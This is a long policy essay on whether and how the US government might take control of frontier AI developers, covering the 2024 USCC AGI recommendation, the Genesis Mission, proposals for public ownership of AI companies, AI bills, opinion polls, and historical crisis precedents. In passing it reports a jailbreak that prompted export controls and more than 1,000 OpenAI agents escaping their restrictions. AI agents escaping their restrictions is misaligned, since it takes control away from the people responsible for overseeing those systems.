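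Kuiken's interview also shows how belief in AGI's power can outweigh a warning about its danger. When Axios asked how the commission had accounted for the possibility of people losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the United States have the capability than China. He acknowledged that there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way.

The commission offered little evidence that China was in such a race. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that "China is racing towards AGI", as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. But the commission's full report, almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its targets were mostly for industrial growth. Two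 months after the commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose quality surprised many Americans. The release showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, but not that Beijing had a state programme to build AGI.

Officials have acted on mistaken beliefs about a rival before. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and their warnings helped justify a large military build-up. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles at the time.

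### Whether the essay influenced the commission

Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated Aschenbrenner's essay, and that Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media. The timing is also consistent with the essay having influenced the commission's proposal, since the commission's report was current to 11 October 2024, which left commissioners about four months to read the essay and draft the proposal. Both documents compared the effort they described to the Manhattan Project.

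None of this shows that the essay caused the recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay as a whole was a well-written version of common wisdom inside the frontier developers. A commissioner with contacts in the technology industry could have heard the idea there. In the Axios interview, Kuiken said that he had proposed it to his fellow commissioners himself. His reason was that the United States should expect China's progress to surprise it and should not rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. He did not mention Aschenbrenner.

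The details of the recommendation suggest that the essay's direct influence was limited. A DX rating and multiyear contracting authority are the ideas of people who know defence procurement, and Kuiken had been a national security aide in the Senate. The recommendation does not include Aschenbrenner's more distinctive proposals, such as a merger of the developers and a coalition of democracies to build AGI. The essay may well have made the idea respectable enough for 12 commissioners to endorse, which would be an important effect. But Kuiken might have made a similar proposal if Aschenbrenner had never written it.

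### The Genesis Mission

Congress had not created the programme by early December 2026. Its closest counterpart in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not mention AGI. The comparison was natural for the Department of Energy, which runs the mission, because its national laboratories grew out of the wartime bomb programme.

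The order directed the department to build a computing platform on which scientists could use AI with federal data, and to list at least 20 scientific problems for them to work on. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, said people overlook that the mission is "AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The official aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

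Frontier developers take part in the Genesis Mission as suppliers and partners. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that the platform, as the Energy Department demonstrated it in July 2026, included a gateway where researchers could pick a company's model and start work without waiting for procurement. The order sets security and data rules for outside partners but gives the department no power over which models the companies train or release.

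The funding is also much smaller than Aschenbrenner expected. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came after large cuts to federal research grants. By July 2026 the Department of Energy had announced 278 awards from a pool of $293 million, the largest of them for nuclear energy. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, equivalent to tens of billions today. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026) described the latest projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the programme still consisted of research grants and was not a government effort to build AGI.

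The commission has meanwhile turned to other concerns, although Kuiken is now its vice chair. The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The main AI proposals listed in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) would require security reviews before Chinese open-weight models enter sensitive uses, and proof from exporters that selling advanced chips to China would not reduce American supply. Both would extend state control over who may use or buy AI technology, without creating a national project to build it.

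### The atomic bomb precedent

Advocates of an AGI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, which began with a small group of scientists trying to persuade President Roosevelt. The physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, another refugee physicist, briefed US Navy officers in March 1939 with little result. Szilard had no access to Roosevelt, so he enlisted Albert Einstein, whose name Roosevelt would recognise, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who could get an appointment with him.

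Einstein signed the letter on 2 August 1939, and Sachs delivered it to Roosevelt on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. The letter warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. It asked only for a contact between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and faster experiments, which private donors would help pay for. "This requires action," Roosevelt told an aide. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Goldman that when he read Aschenbrenner's essay, he imagined a general responding in the same words.

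The government responded slowly. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met within ten days. It approved $6,000 for Fermi's research, but the money took months to arrive. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses this episode to show how badly governments handle the early stages of a new technology, and he cites Szilard's belief that official delays set the work back by at least a year. The letter did secure an official channel and some funding for the research that led to the first reactor in 1942. But two years after Sachs's visit, the United States still had no programme to build a bomb.

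British scientists gave the Americans a much stronger case. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their figure was too low, but it showed that an aircraft might be able to carry a bomb. The British government formed a secret committee, code-named MAUD, to check the idea, and in July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to produce it would cost about £5 million, and that enough for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

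Even this report had little effect on Briggs, the first American official to receive it, who locked his copy in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked with the MAUD committee, flew to the United States in August 1941, discovered this and began lobbying other scientists. The report also reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt and could see him in person. Bush presented the British findings to the president on 9 October. Roosevelt approved a faster effort and asked what a bomb would cost, but reserved the decision to build one. The expanded programme was being organised on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the army took charge of construction in 1942.

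The later push had a costed technical case, an official able to act and a war, and none of these was enough alone. Europe had been at war for almost two years while Briggs's committee achieved little, and Bush had supervised uranium research since June 1940 without starting a bomb programme. The British estimates changed his view of what could be built before the war ended, once they got past Briggs. Pearl Harbor then made it much easier to obtain money, labour and factories, although Roosevelt had already approved the faster effort.

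The 2024 AGI recommendation had more in common with Einstein's letter than with the MAUD report. Martina and Tong noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies, and its members were advisers who could not start a programme themselves. The United States was also not at war with China. To match the MAUD report, advocates would need to give a president or a defence secretary a design, a cost estimate and a completion date, along with reasons to believe them.

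Such a case might still fail, because private developers are already trying to build AGI with their investors' money, whereas in 1941 no company was going to build an atomic bomb unless a government paid for it. An official who expects AGI soon can therefore let the companies continue and take control later. The argument that the technology is feasible and valuable was decisive for the bomb, but it is a weaker argument for a government AI project. Advocates must also show that the companies would build AGI unsafely, or that a foreign state would steal it.

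The precedent also shows that officials can start a program to beat a rival that is not seriously competing. Roosevelt's advisers reasonably feared a German bomb, but Germany never mounted a full-scale effort to build one. The Americans continued after this became clear, and Soviet spies obtained their secrets. Politicians, soldiers and scientists later fought over who would run atomic energy.

### Influence and prediction

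Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable could help bring one about. Officials who accept it no longer have to ask whether the state should take control, only when and how, so the claim can help persuade them even if he doesn't answer the objections to state control. He then argues that, if the project is coming anyway, it would be better to start early.

Other people's responses to the forecast may also make it more likely to come true. Developers who expect to join a national project have a reason to build classified facilities and hire former officials, which would make a merger easier. Chinese leaders who read that an American commission wants to race to AGI have a reason to start their own programme, which would create the threat the commission described. Investors may profit from the forecast too. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside the essay, and by October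 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, with holdings in chip and power companies that would probably gain from a huge public building programme. This gives him a financial interest in others believing his arguments, though it does not make them wrong. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely by giving opponents time to organise.

Showing that the essay influenced officials, rather than accurately predicting what they would do, requires evidence of what they thought before it appeared. The commission held a hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before the essay was published. If notes or drafts from that time already proposed an AGI programme, the essay could at most have strengthened an existing plan. Unusual details that appear in both the essay and the officials' proposal are also evidence of influence, since two people can easily arrive at the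 Manhattan Project analogy independently but are less likely to invent the same unusual contract. Officials' accounts are useful but unreliable, because officials may prefer to present an idea as their own. Advocates may also claim too much credit.

Comparing people who received the same message also helps. Briggs and Bush both saw the British findings, and only Bush took them to the president. The findings clearly affected what Bush did, but their effect depended on who received them. Researchers could do something similar today by recording officials' views before and after a briefing on AGI and comparing them with the views of colleagues who have not yet attended one.

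A forecast coming true is weak evidence that it had any influence. Aschenbrenner predicted that the national security state would become involved in frontier AI, and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models fit that prediction. But the reported jailbreak prompted those controls, and the Commerce Department might have imposed them even if nobody in Washington had read his essay.

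## How public campaigns and bills change what is politically possible

An advocate who cannot get a meeting with the president can still try to change which proposals the president and Congress take seriously. A bill that never passes may introduce legislators to an option they had not considered. A radical enough bill may also make a smaller measure look like a compromise. Other legislators can then copy the bill's finished legal text with almost no effort.

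Government ownership of AI companies is a useful test of these effects. By June 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI had all spoken in favour of some version of it. The order in which they spoke is some evidence of who influenced whom.

### From Intel to OpenAI

In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run fund that invests on the public's behalf. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the order did not cite AI as a reason for the fund. Leddy also quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who says no formal fund exists and a president cannot create one by executive order.

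The administration acquired shares anyway. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to let the government take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker. The price was up to $8.9 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) notes that Washington had already promised Intel this money under existing programmes.

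Intel said at the time that the government would have no board seat and would, with limited exceptions, vote as the board recommended. The stake therefore gave the government little formal power, although the president could put pressure on Intel without shares, as he had just done by demanding that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. By contrast, the 2025 U.S. Steel deal gave the government a golden share, which let it veto some of the company's decisions without a large investment.

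The Intel stake also made money. By June 2026 it was worth about $50 billion, according to the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, and Trump had said he should have asked for more. The Commerce Department had promised about $2 billion in grants to nine companies in the quantum computing market in exchange for shares.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies would donate the first shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. The government would probably still need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to place them in a government-affiliated body.

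### Sanders's plan and Trump's reply

On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in the *New York Times* that the public take half of each large AI company. Three days later the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had held early talks with AI companies about voluntary contributions of shares. Trump confirmed the report on 5 June. He said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

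The text of Sanders's bill followed on 18 June. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each company would hand over shares in proportion to those outstanding, apparently including any special voting stock that founders use to keep control.

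A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a shareholder majority but could not approve one alone. Shareholders rarely vote on training runs or model releases, so the commission's influence over those would depend mostly on its seats on each company's board.

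Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth less than $1 trillion at the time, so most of the fund would be shares in other businesses, probably chipmakers and the AI divisions of large technology companies. Owners would almost certainly sue, arguing that a compulsory transfer of half a company, whatever Congress calls it, is a taking that requires compensation.

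In July, news outlets reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of the company. According to Mint, he also wanted other leading developers to contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund. At OpenAI's June valuation of more than $850 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $43 billion, while Sanders's tax would take about $425 billion.

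By November the Cato Institute had counted federal stakes in 41 companies, and DeHaven said the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. None of the companies that CBS News named was a frontier developer. On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" to own part of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he said it was "probably not too late". Mint found no evidence of talks with Nvidia.

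| Version | Size of stake | Status in early December 2026 | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel deal, August 2025 | About 10 per cent | Completed without a vote in Congress | No board seat; government usually votes with the board |
| U.S. Steel deal, 2025 | One golden share | In force | Veto over some company decisions |
| OpenAI's fund and reported offer, April and July 2026 | 5 per cent in the July reports | Company proposal; would probably need Congress | A share of returns; no reported veto or board seat |
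| Trump's "partnership", June 2026 | Unspecified | Under discussion | Unspecified |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 per cent | Not enacted | Voting shares, board seats, power to block decisions |
| Nvidia stake, November 2026 | Unspecified | Talk only | Unspecified |

### Whether Sanders influenced Trump

Trump endorsed public stakes in AI companies four days after Sanders proposed them, but he may not have got the idea from Sanders. His administration had bought a stake in Intel ten months earlier. CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing public stakes in AI companies with Altman for more than a year, and Trump said he had been considering the idea for as long. Trump had an obvious reason to deny taking it from Sanders, but OpenAI's April paper confirms that a version of it was circulating before June.

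Some of the influence probably ran the other way. Sanders's summary cites OpenAI's fund, and a similar proposal from Anthropic, as evidence that his plan was not outlandish. A company that proposes a public fund for its own reasons can therefore help a campaigner who wants much more than the company intended to give. Reason, which called the plan the worst idea of Sanders's career, argued that Trump's deals had already made federal ownership feel "terribly normal".

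The details also suggest that Sanders had little effect on what the White House wanted. Unlike earlier plans, his was compulsory, took half of each company and gave an independent commission votes to block decisions. The scheme Trump described had none of these features. Both would pay households from AI companies' shares, but OpenAI's paper had already proposed this. Sanders told reporters that he had not spoken to the White House about his plan and had no official cosponsors, according to Fortune. Administration officials disagreed about how to use any shares. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

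Sanders may have had more effect on when Trump spoke and how politically safe it was. A Republican president takes less risk in proposing public ownership when his own voters are angry at AI companies and a prominent opponent has asked for far more. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes months of attacks on the industry by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives. Fortune reported that he blamed AI executives, who he said had advertised the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits.

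Altman's reported offer looks like a better example of a radical demand producing a moderate concession. He met Sanders on 3 June, and the 5 per cent figure surfaced a month later. But OpenAI had already suggested donated shares in April, and it had other possible reasons to concede something, so Sanders's demand can explain at most the size of the offer.

Two online experiments published in 2022 by the sociologists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg also give some reason for doubt. Participants read about a social movement with a moderate and a radical faction. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when they only made more extreme demands. Sanders made an extreme demand through a newspaper article and a bill, so the experiments suggest that he would not have increased voters' support for a smaller stake. However,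 they didn't test how companies bargain, and an executive who fears losing half of a business may still offer 5% of it.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI, partly because developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that if taxpayers rescue the industry after a crash, they should receive the companies in return. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) says that executives who predict devastating job losses have little reason to call partial nationalisation unfair.

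Reason replies that influence does not create ownership, since every inventor builds on earlier work. Sanders's argument from training data may show that AI companies owe people money, but not that a commission should be able to veto a model. Many of the people who wrote the training data are not American, and his fund would pay them nothing.

Sanders also argues that a few billionaires should not decide the future of the technology behind closed doors and that the public must be able to slow it down. This argument supports state control more directly. But Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public shareholding ties the public interest to corporate profits. If households receive an annual payment from AI shares, voters have a reason to oppose any pause that would lower the share price, such as the one Sanders later proposed.

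The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further. His essay *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Ackerman notes that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but still works on it. He argues that outsiders cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to inflate share prices. Either way, he thinks the public should not have to trust the companies' executives.

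Many readers took the essay for a call to bail the companies out. In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman explained that he wanted to pay the owners nothing, whereas France compensated shareholders generously when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He called this a question of sovereignty and proposed using the Defense Production Act. Since the Act no longer allows general seizures, with or without payment, a court would almost certainly stop a president who followed his advice.

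But Ackerman was mainly trying to change what people regard as possible, not giving legal advice. He wrote that he wanted the American left to "get comfortable talking about taking industries away from their oligarchs". A harder problem for his argument is that he also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalisation would give the technology to the government that runs the military and the intelligence agencies.

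### Bills and borrowed text

U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put nationalisation into a bill eight months before Sanders's article. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, provide their code, training data and model weights. Deploying a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day.

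The bill would tell the Department of Energy to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The bill would not itself nationalise anything, but the provision on nationalisation can matter even if officials never recommend a takeover, because they would have to work out how one might be done and would then have a plan ready in an emergency.

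The same phrase about nationalisation later appeared in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. The Cairo Review quotes the phrase from her draft and interprets it as contingency planning. It almost certainly came from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because her testing programme has the same name, department, 90-day deadline and demand for weights as theirs.

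Few supporters of Blackburn's draft probably noticed that it tells the Department of Energy to study taking over AI developers. Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the testing programme but not nationalisation, and presents the draft as a way to help American companies win the AI race. Blackburn had been working on the draft with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Opponents did notice the provision, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticised it. The article also warned that collecting model weights in a department that hackers have repeatedly breached would make them easier to steal.

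Sanders returned with a bill that involves no ownership but much more control. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, soon after OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had escaped their restrictions. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

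The effect of this bill would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A regulator could argue that models already on sale meet that test. Hawley and Blumenthal had used very similar language, and had also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify. But their definition covered only systems that could also act autonomously for long periods and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A few changes to a definition that Congress wrote for a study could thus produce a ban on existing products.

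Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the bill went nowhere, it showed Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them and anyone else can reuse the text.

### What voters say about ownership

Two polling organisations asked Americans about public ownership of AI companies within a week of each other in June 2026 and got almost opposite answers. When The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adults, "Should the U.S. government own part of AI companies?", 19 per cent said yes, 51 per cent said no and 30 per cent were not sure.

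Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about Senator Sanders's proposal to require AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 per cent among the 849 people whose question did not name Sanders and 64 per cent among the 841 whose question did.

Verasight did not offer "not sure" as an answer, which explains part of the difference. But excluding YouGov's undecided respondents raises support for ownership only to 27 per cent, so the wording probably matters more. YouGov asked about the government owning companies, while Verasight asked about companies giving shares to the public. Sanders's plan fits both descriptions, because the "fund owned by the American public" would sit in the Treasury under commissioners nominated by the president. In a campaign, voters would hear both descriptions, one from supporters and the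 other from opponents, so neither poll predicts how they would vote.

Sanders's name seems to have put off Republicans in particular. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), their support fell from 59 to 48 per cent when the question named him. The five-point drop in the whole sample could easily be chance, and the Republican figures come from smaller groups with larger margins of error. Still, an advocate who wants Republican votes for public ownership would do well to find a Republican sponsor.

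People also seem to accept particular deals more readily than the principle behind them. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 23 per cent of 1,000 voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant ownership stake in a private company, but 43 per cent favoured its purchase of a stake in Intel. Another poll that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), found 62 per cent support for stakes in firms that take part in national security and receive taxpayers' money.

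Many people who want a share of AI wealth would rather receive cash than own stock. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that a payment from a tax on AI profits was the first choice in almost every group. Only the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and similar measures. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), about 40 per cent of 1,000 adults said they would ask policymakers to tax AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for every American, more than chose any of the other six options. A government could meet that demand without gaining any say over AI development.

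Government control without ownership is more popular still. In Verasight's June survey, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing a system "found to pose a risk". Asked who should usually win a safety dispute, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent chose AI companies and 35 per cent were unsure. The 81 per cent figure is probably inflated, because the question described a system already found to be risky and again had no undecided option. Even so, advocates who mainly want the state to be able to stop a dangerous model may find it easier to ask for that power than for shares.

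### How often campaigns change policy

Popular proposals often fail. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. When about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time.

The best evidence on lobbying comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues (2009). It followed a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002, and drew on interviews with people on the different sides. About 60 per cent of the campaigns to change policy failed. Each side's resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that defending the status quo was the greatest advantage, because a bill's opponents need to stop it at only one of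 many stages, and officials have little time for issues that are not urgent. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially.

The study's 40 per cent figure can't be applied to Sanders's ownership bill, because the study sampled issues that already had lobbyists working on them. Most bills attract little attention, and only a few per cent become law. Sanders had no cosponsors when he published the bill's text, and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The study also measured whether policy changed, so it would miss a campaign that only made an idea respectable for a later Congress.

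The finding about resources is more encouraging for advocates, since AI companies can easily outspend them. But money may matter less in these figures partly because wealthy groups often lobby on both sides of an issue. It could matter more in a dispute over ownership of AI companies, where nearly all the money would probably be on one side.

A president can avoid much of this resistance by acting alone. Trump announced a government stake in Intel within days of attacking its chief executive, without a vote in Congress. Once a president has acted, the status quo favours those who want to keep the arrangement. In Napolitan's August 2025 poll, voters said by 43 to 32 per cent that the government should sell its Intel shares as quickly as possible, but it still held them fifteen months later.

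## How crises turn proposals into control

Governments leave many of their powers unused until something goes wrong, so state control of an industry tends to grow in jumps. This is largely because blame shifts after a disaster. Before a disaster, an official who imposes a costly safety rule has to answer for the cost, and nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Afterward, the official has to explain why there was no rule, and legislators who would have let a safety bill die in committee no longer want voters to see them do it.

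The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain which proposals governments adopt in a crisis, and the economist Robert Higgs tried to explain how much of their new power they keep once it is over.

### Windows and ratchets

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that a major change needs a problem that officials feel they must address, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions that favour action, such as a new president or a shift in the public mood. Each develops largely on its own, so specialists may refine a proposal for a decade without political support, or officials may face an alarming problem with no workable solution. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens. It usually closes soon, because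 the public loses interest or officials decide they have done enough.

Advocates can present a proposal as the answer to a problem it wasn't originally meant to solve. Kingdon described how supporters of public transport presented it first as a solution to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortage.

His theory implies that advocates should draft legislation before the crisis. A bill needs definitions, an agency to enforce it, a budget and sponsors. These can take months to arrange, and a window may close within weeks. But the theory is hard to disprove, because if a well-prepared proposal fails after a disaster, a defender of the theory can always say that the political conditions were not right.

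Higgs, a libertarian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power works like a ratchet. It grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He cared more about which decisions a government may make than about how much it spends. New agencies defend their powers, and so do the people who benefit from them. Courts that approve one emergency measure leave a precedent for the next, and the public gets used to it. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country. A president could now cut off an AI developer's foreign investors using emergency powers that descend from the same law.

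Some emergency powers disappear, as the Defense Production Act's requisition power did in 1953. Governments have also grown in decades without a crisis, so it is hard to tell how much of their postwar growth the war caused. Still, if Higgs is even partly right, advocates should pay close attention to the terms of any emergency power, because those terms may become permanent. Before a crisis, supporters of state control would need to have wording ready for an agency with its own staff and money, and opponents would need wording for an expiry date.

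### The railways

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, hundreds of private companies ran its railways. Their executives set up a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily, but the companies still competed for freight, and antitrust law discouraged them from pooling it. Government agencies marked so many shipments as urgent that the label became useless. By the end of the year, loaded wagons had backed up behind the Atlantic ports while shippers elsewhere could not find empty ones. President Wilson announced on 26 December that the government would take over the railways, and it did so two days later.

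An army funding law of August 1916 gave President Woodrow Wilson the legal authority to take over transport systems in wartime. In early December 1917, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that had regulated railways since 1887, told Congress that the country needed to run them as one system. Permanent public ownership was a familiar but unpopular idea. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, had proposed it in 1906 and found little support even in his own party.

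In March 1918, Congress guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their average operating income in the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty.

Government control brought railway workers higher wages and made it easier for them to organise unions. In 1919 their unions backed a plan by the lawyer Glenn Plumb to keep the railways in public hands, under which the government would buy them with bonds and a public corporation would run them. Workers, managers and the president would each choose a third of its directors. Congress rejected the plan, as it had rejected a proposal by William McAdoo, the first head of the wartime railway administration, to extend federal control for five years. By then the war was over, Republicans had taken control of Congress, and a wave of strikes had made many Americans suspicious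 of anything that resembled socialism. The railways went back to their owners on 1 March 1920.

In Kingdon's terms, the Plumb Plan was a detailed proposal that arrived after the policy window had closed. The unions could hardly have persuaded Wilson to adopt it in December 1917, but they might have resisted the 1918 law's deadline for returning the railroads to their owners if they had already had an alternative.

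The government kept power over the railways after giving up possession of them. The Transportation Act of 1920 let the Interstate Commerce Commission set minimum rates, approve new issues of railway shares and bonds, and decide whether a company could build or abandon a line. Congress removed most of the controls on rates only in 1976 and 1980. This fits Higgs's claim about authority, although the commission had been gaining powers since 1906 and would probably have gained some of these without a war.

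### Airport security

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, private companies screened passengers at American airports under contract to the airlines. Pay was so low that the average screener at many large airports left within a year. Presidential commissions proposed tighter security after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and again after the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which many people at first took for another bombing. The second commission recommended in 1997 that the Federal Aviation Administration certify screening companies, but the agency was still finishing the rule when the attacks happened.

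Congress then went much further than certification. On 11 October the Senate voted 100–0 to make the screeners federal employees. The Bush administration and House Republicans preferred private contractors under federal supervision, and the House passed a bill along those lines on 1 November. The compromise gave the work to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, but provided for contractors at five trial airports and let other airports apply to use them later. President Bush signed it on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. The new agency hired more than 50,000 people over the following year.

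The case supports Kingdon only in part, because the most fully prepared proposal was certification and Congress chose something more radical. But federal screening was also easy to design, since the job already existed and legislators mainly had to change the employer. Within two weeks of the attacks, congressional auditors gave them a list of options that included a new federal agency. A law to license AI models would be much harder to improvise, because legislators would have to define which models it covers and what makes a model safe.

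The remedy also didn't match the cause very closely. Federal rules at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a better-paid screener could have let the hijackers' knives through. After an AI disaster, officials may likewise respond to the most visible failure, so advocates preparing for one can't assume that officials will adopt the measure that would have prevented it.

Twenty-five years later, the Transportation Security Administration still screens passengers at most American airports. The 2001 law also created a security fee on air tickets. In 2013 Congress raised the fee and used part of the money to reduce the federal deficit, which gave legislators with no interest in airports a reason to keep the fee, much as Higgs would have expected.

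The two laws also had different defaults. The 1918 law required the government to hand the railways back, so the unions needed a new law to keep them public. The 2001 law set no date for returning screening to private companies, so anyone who wanted it returned had to persuade Congress. Two cases can't prove that the default decided the outcome, but a return date is a short provision that advocates on either side could draft in advance.

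### Mythos and the executive order

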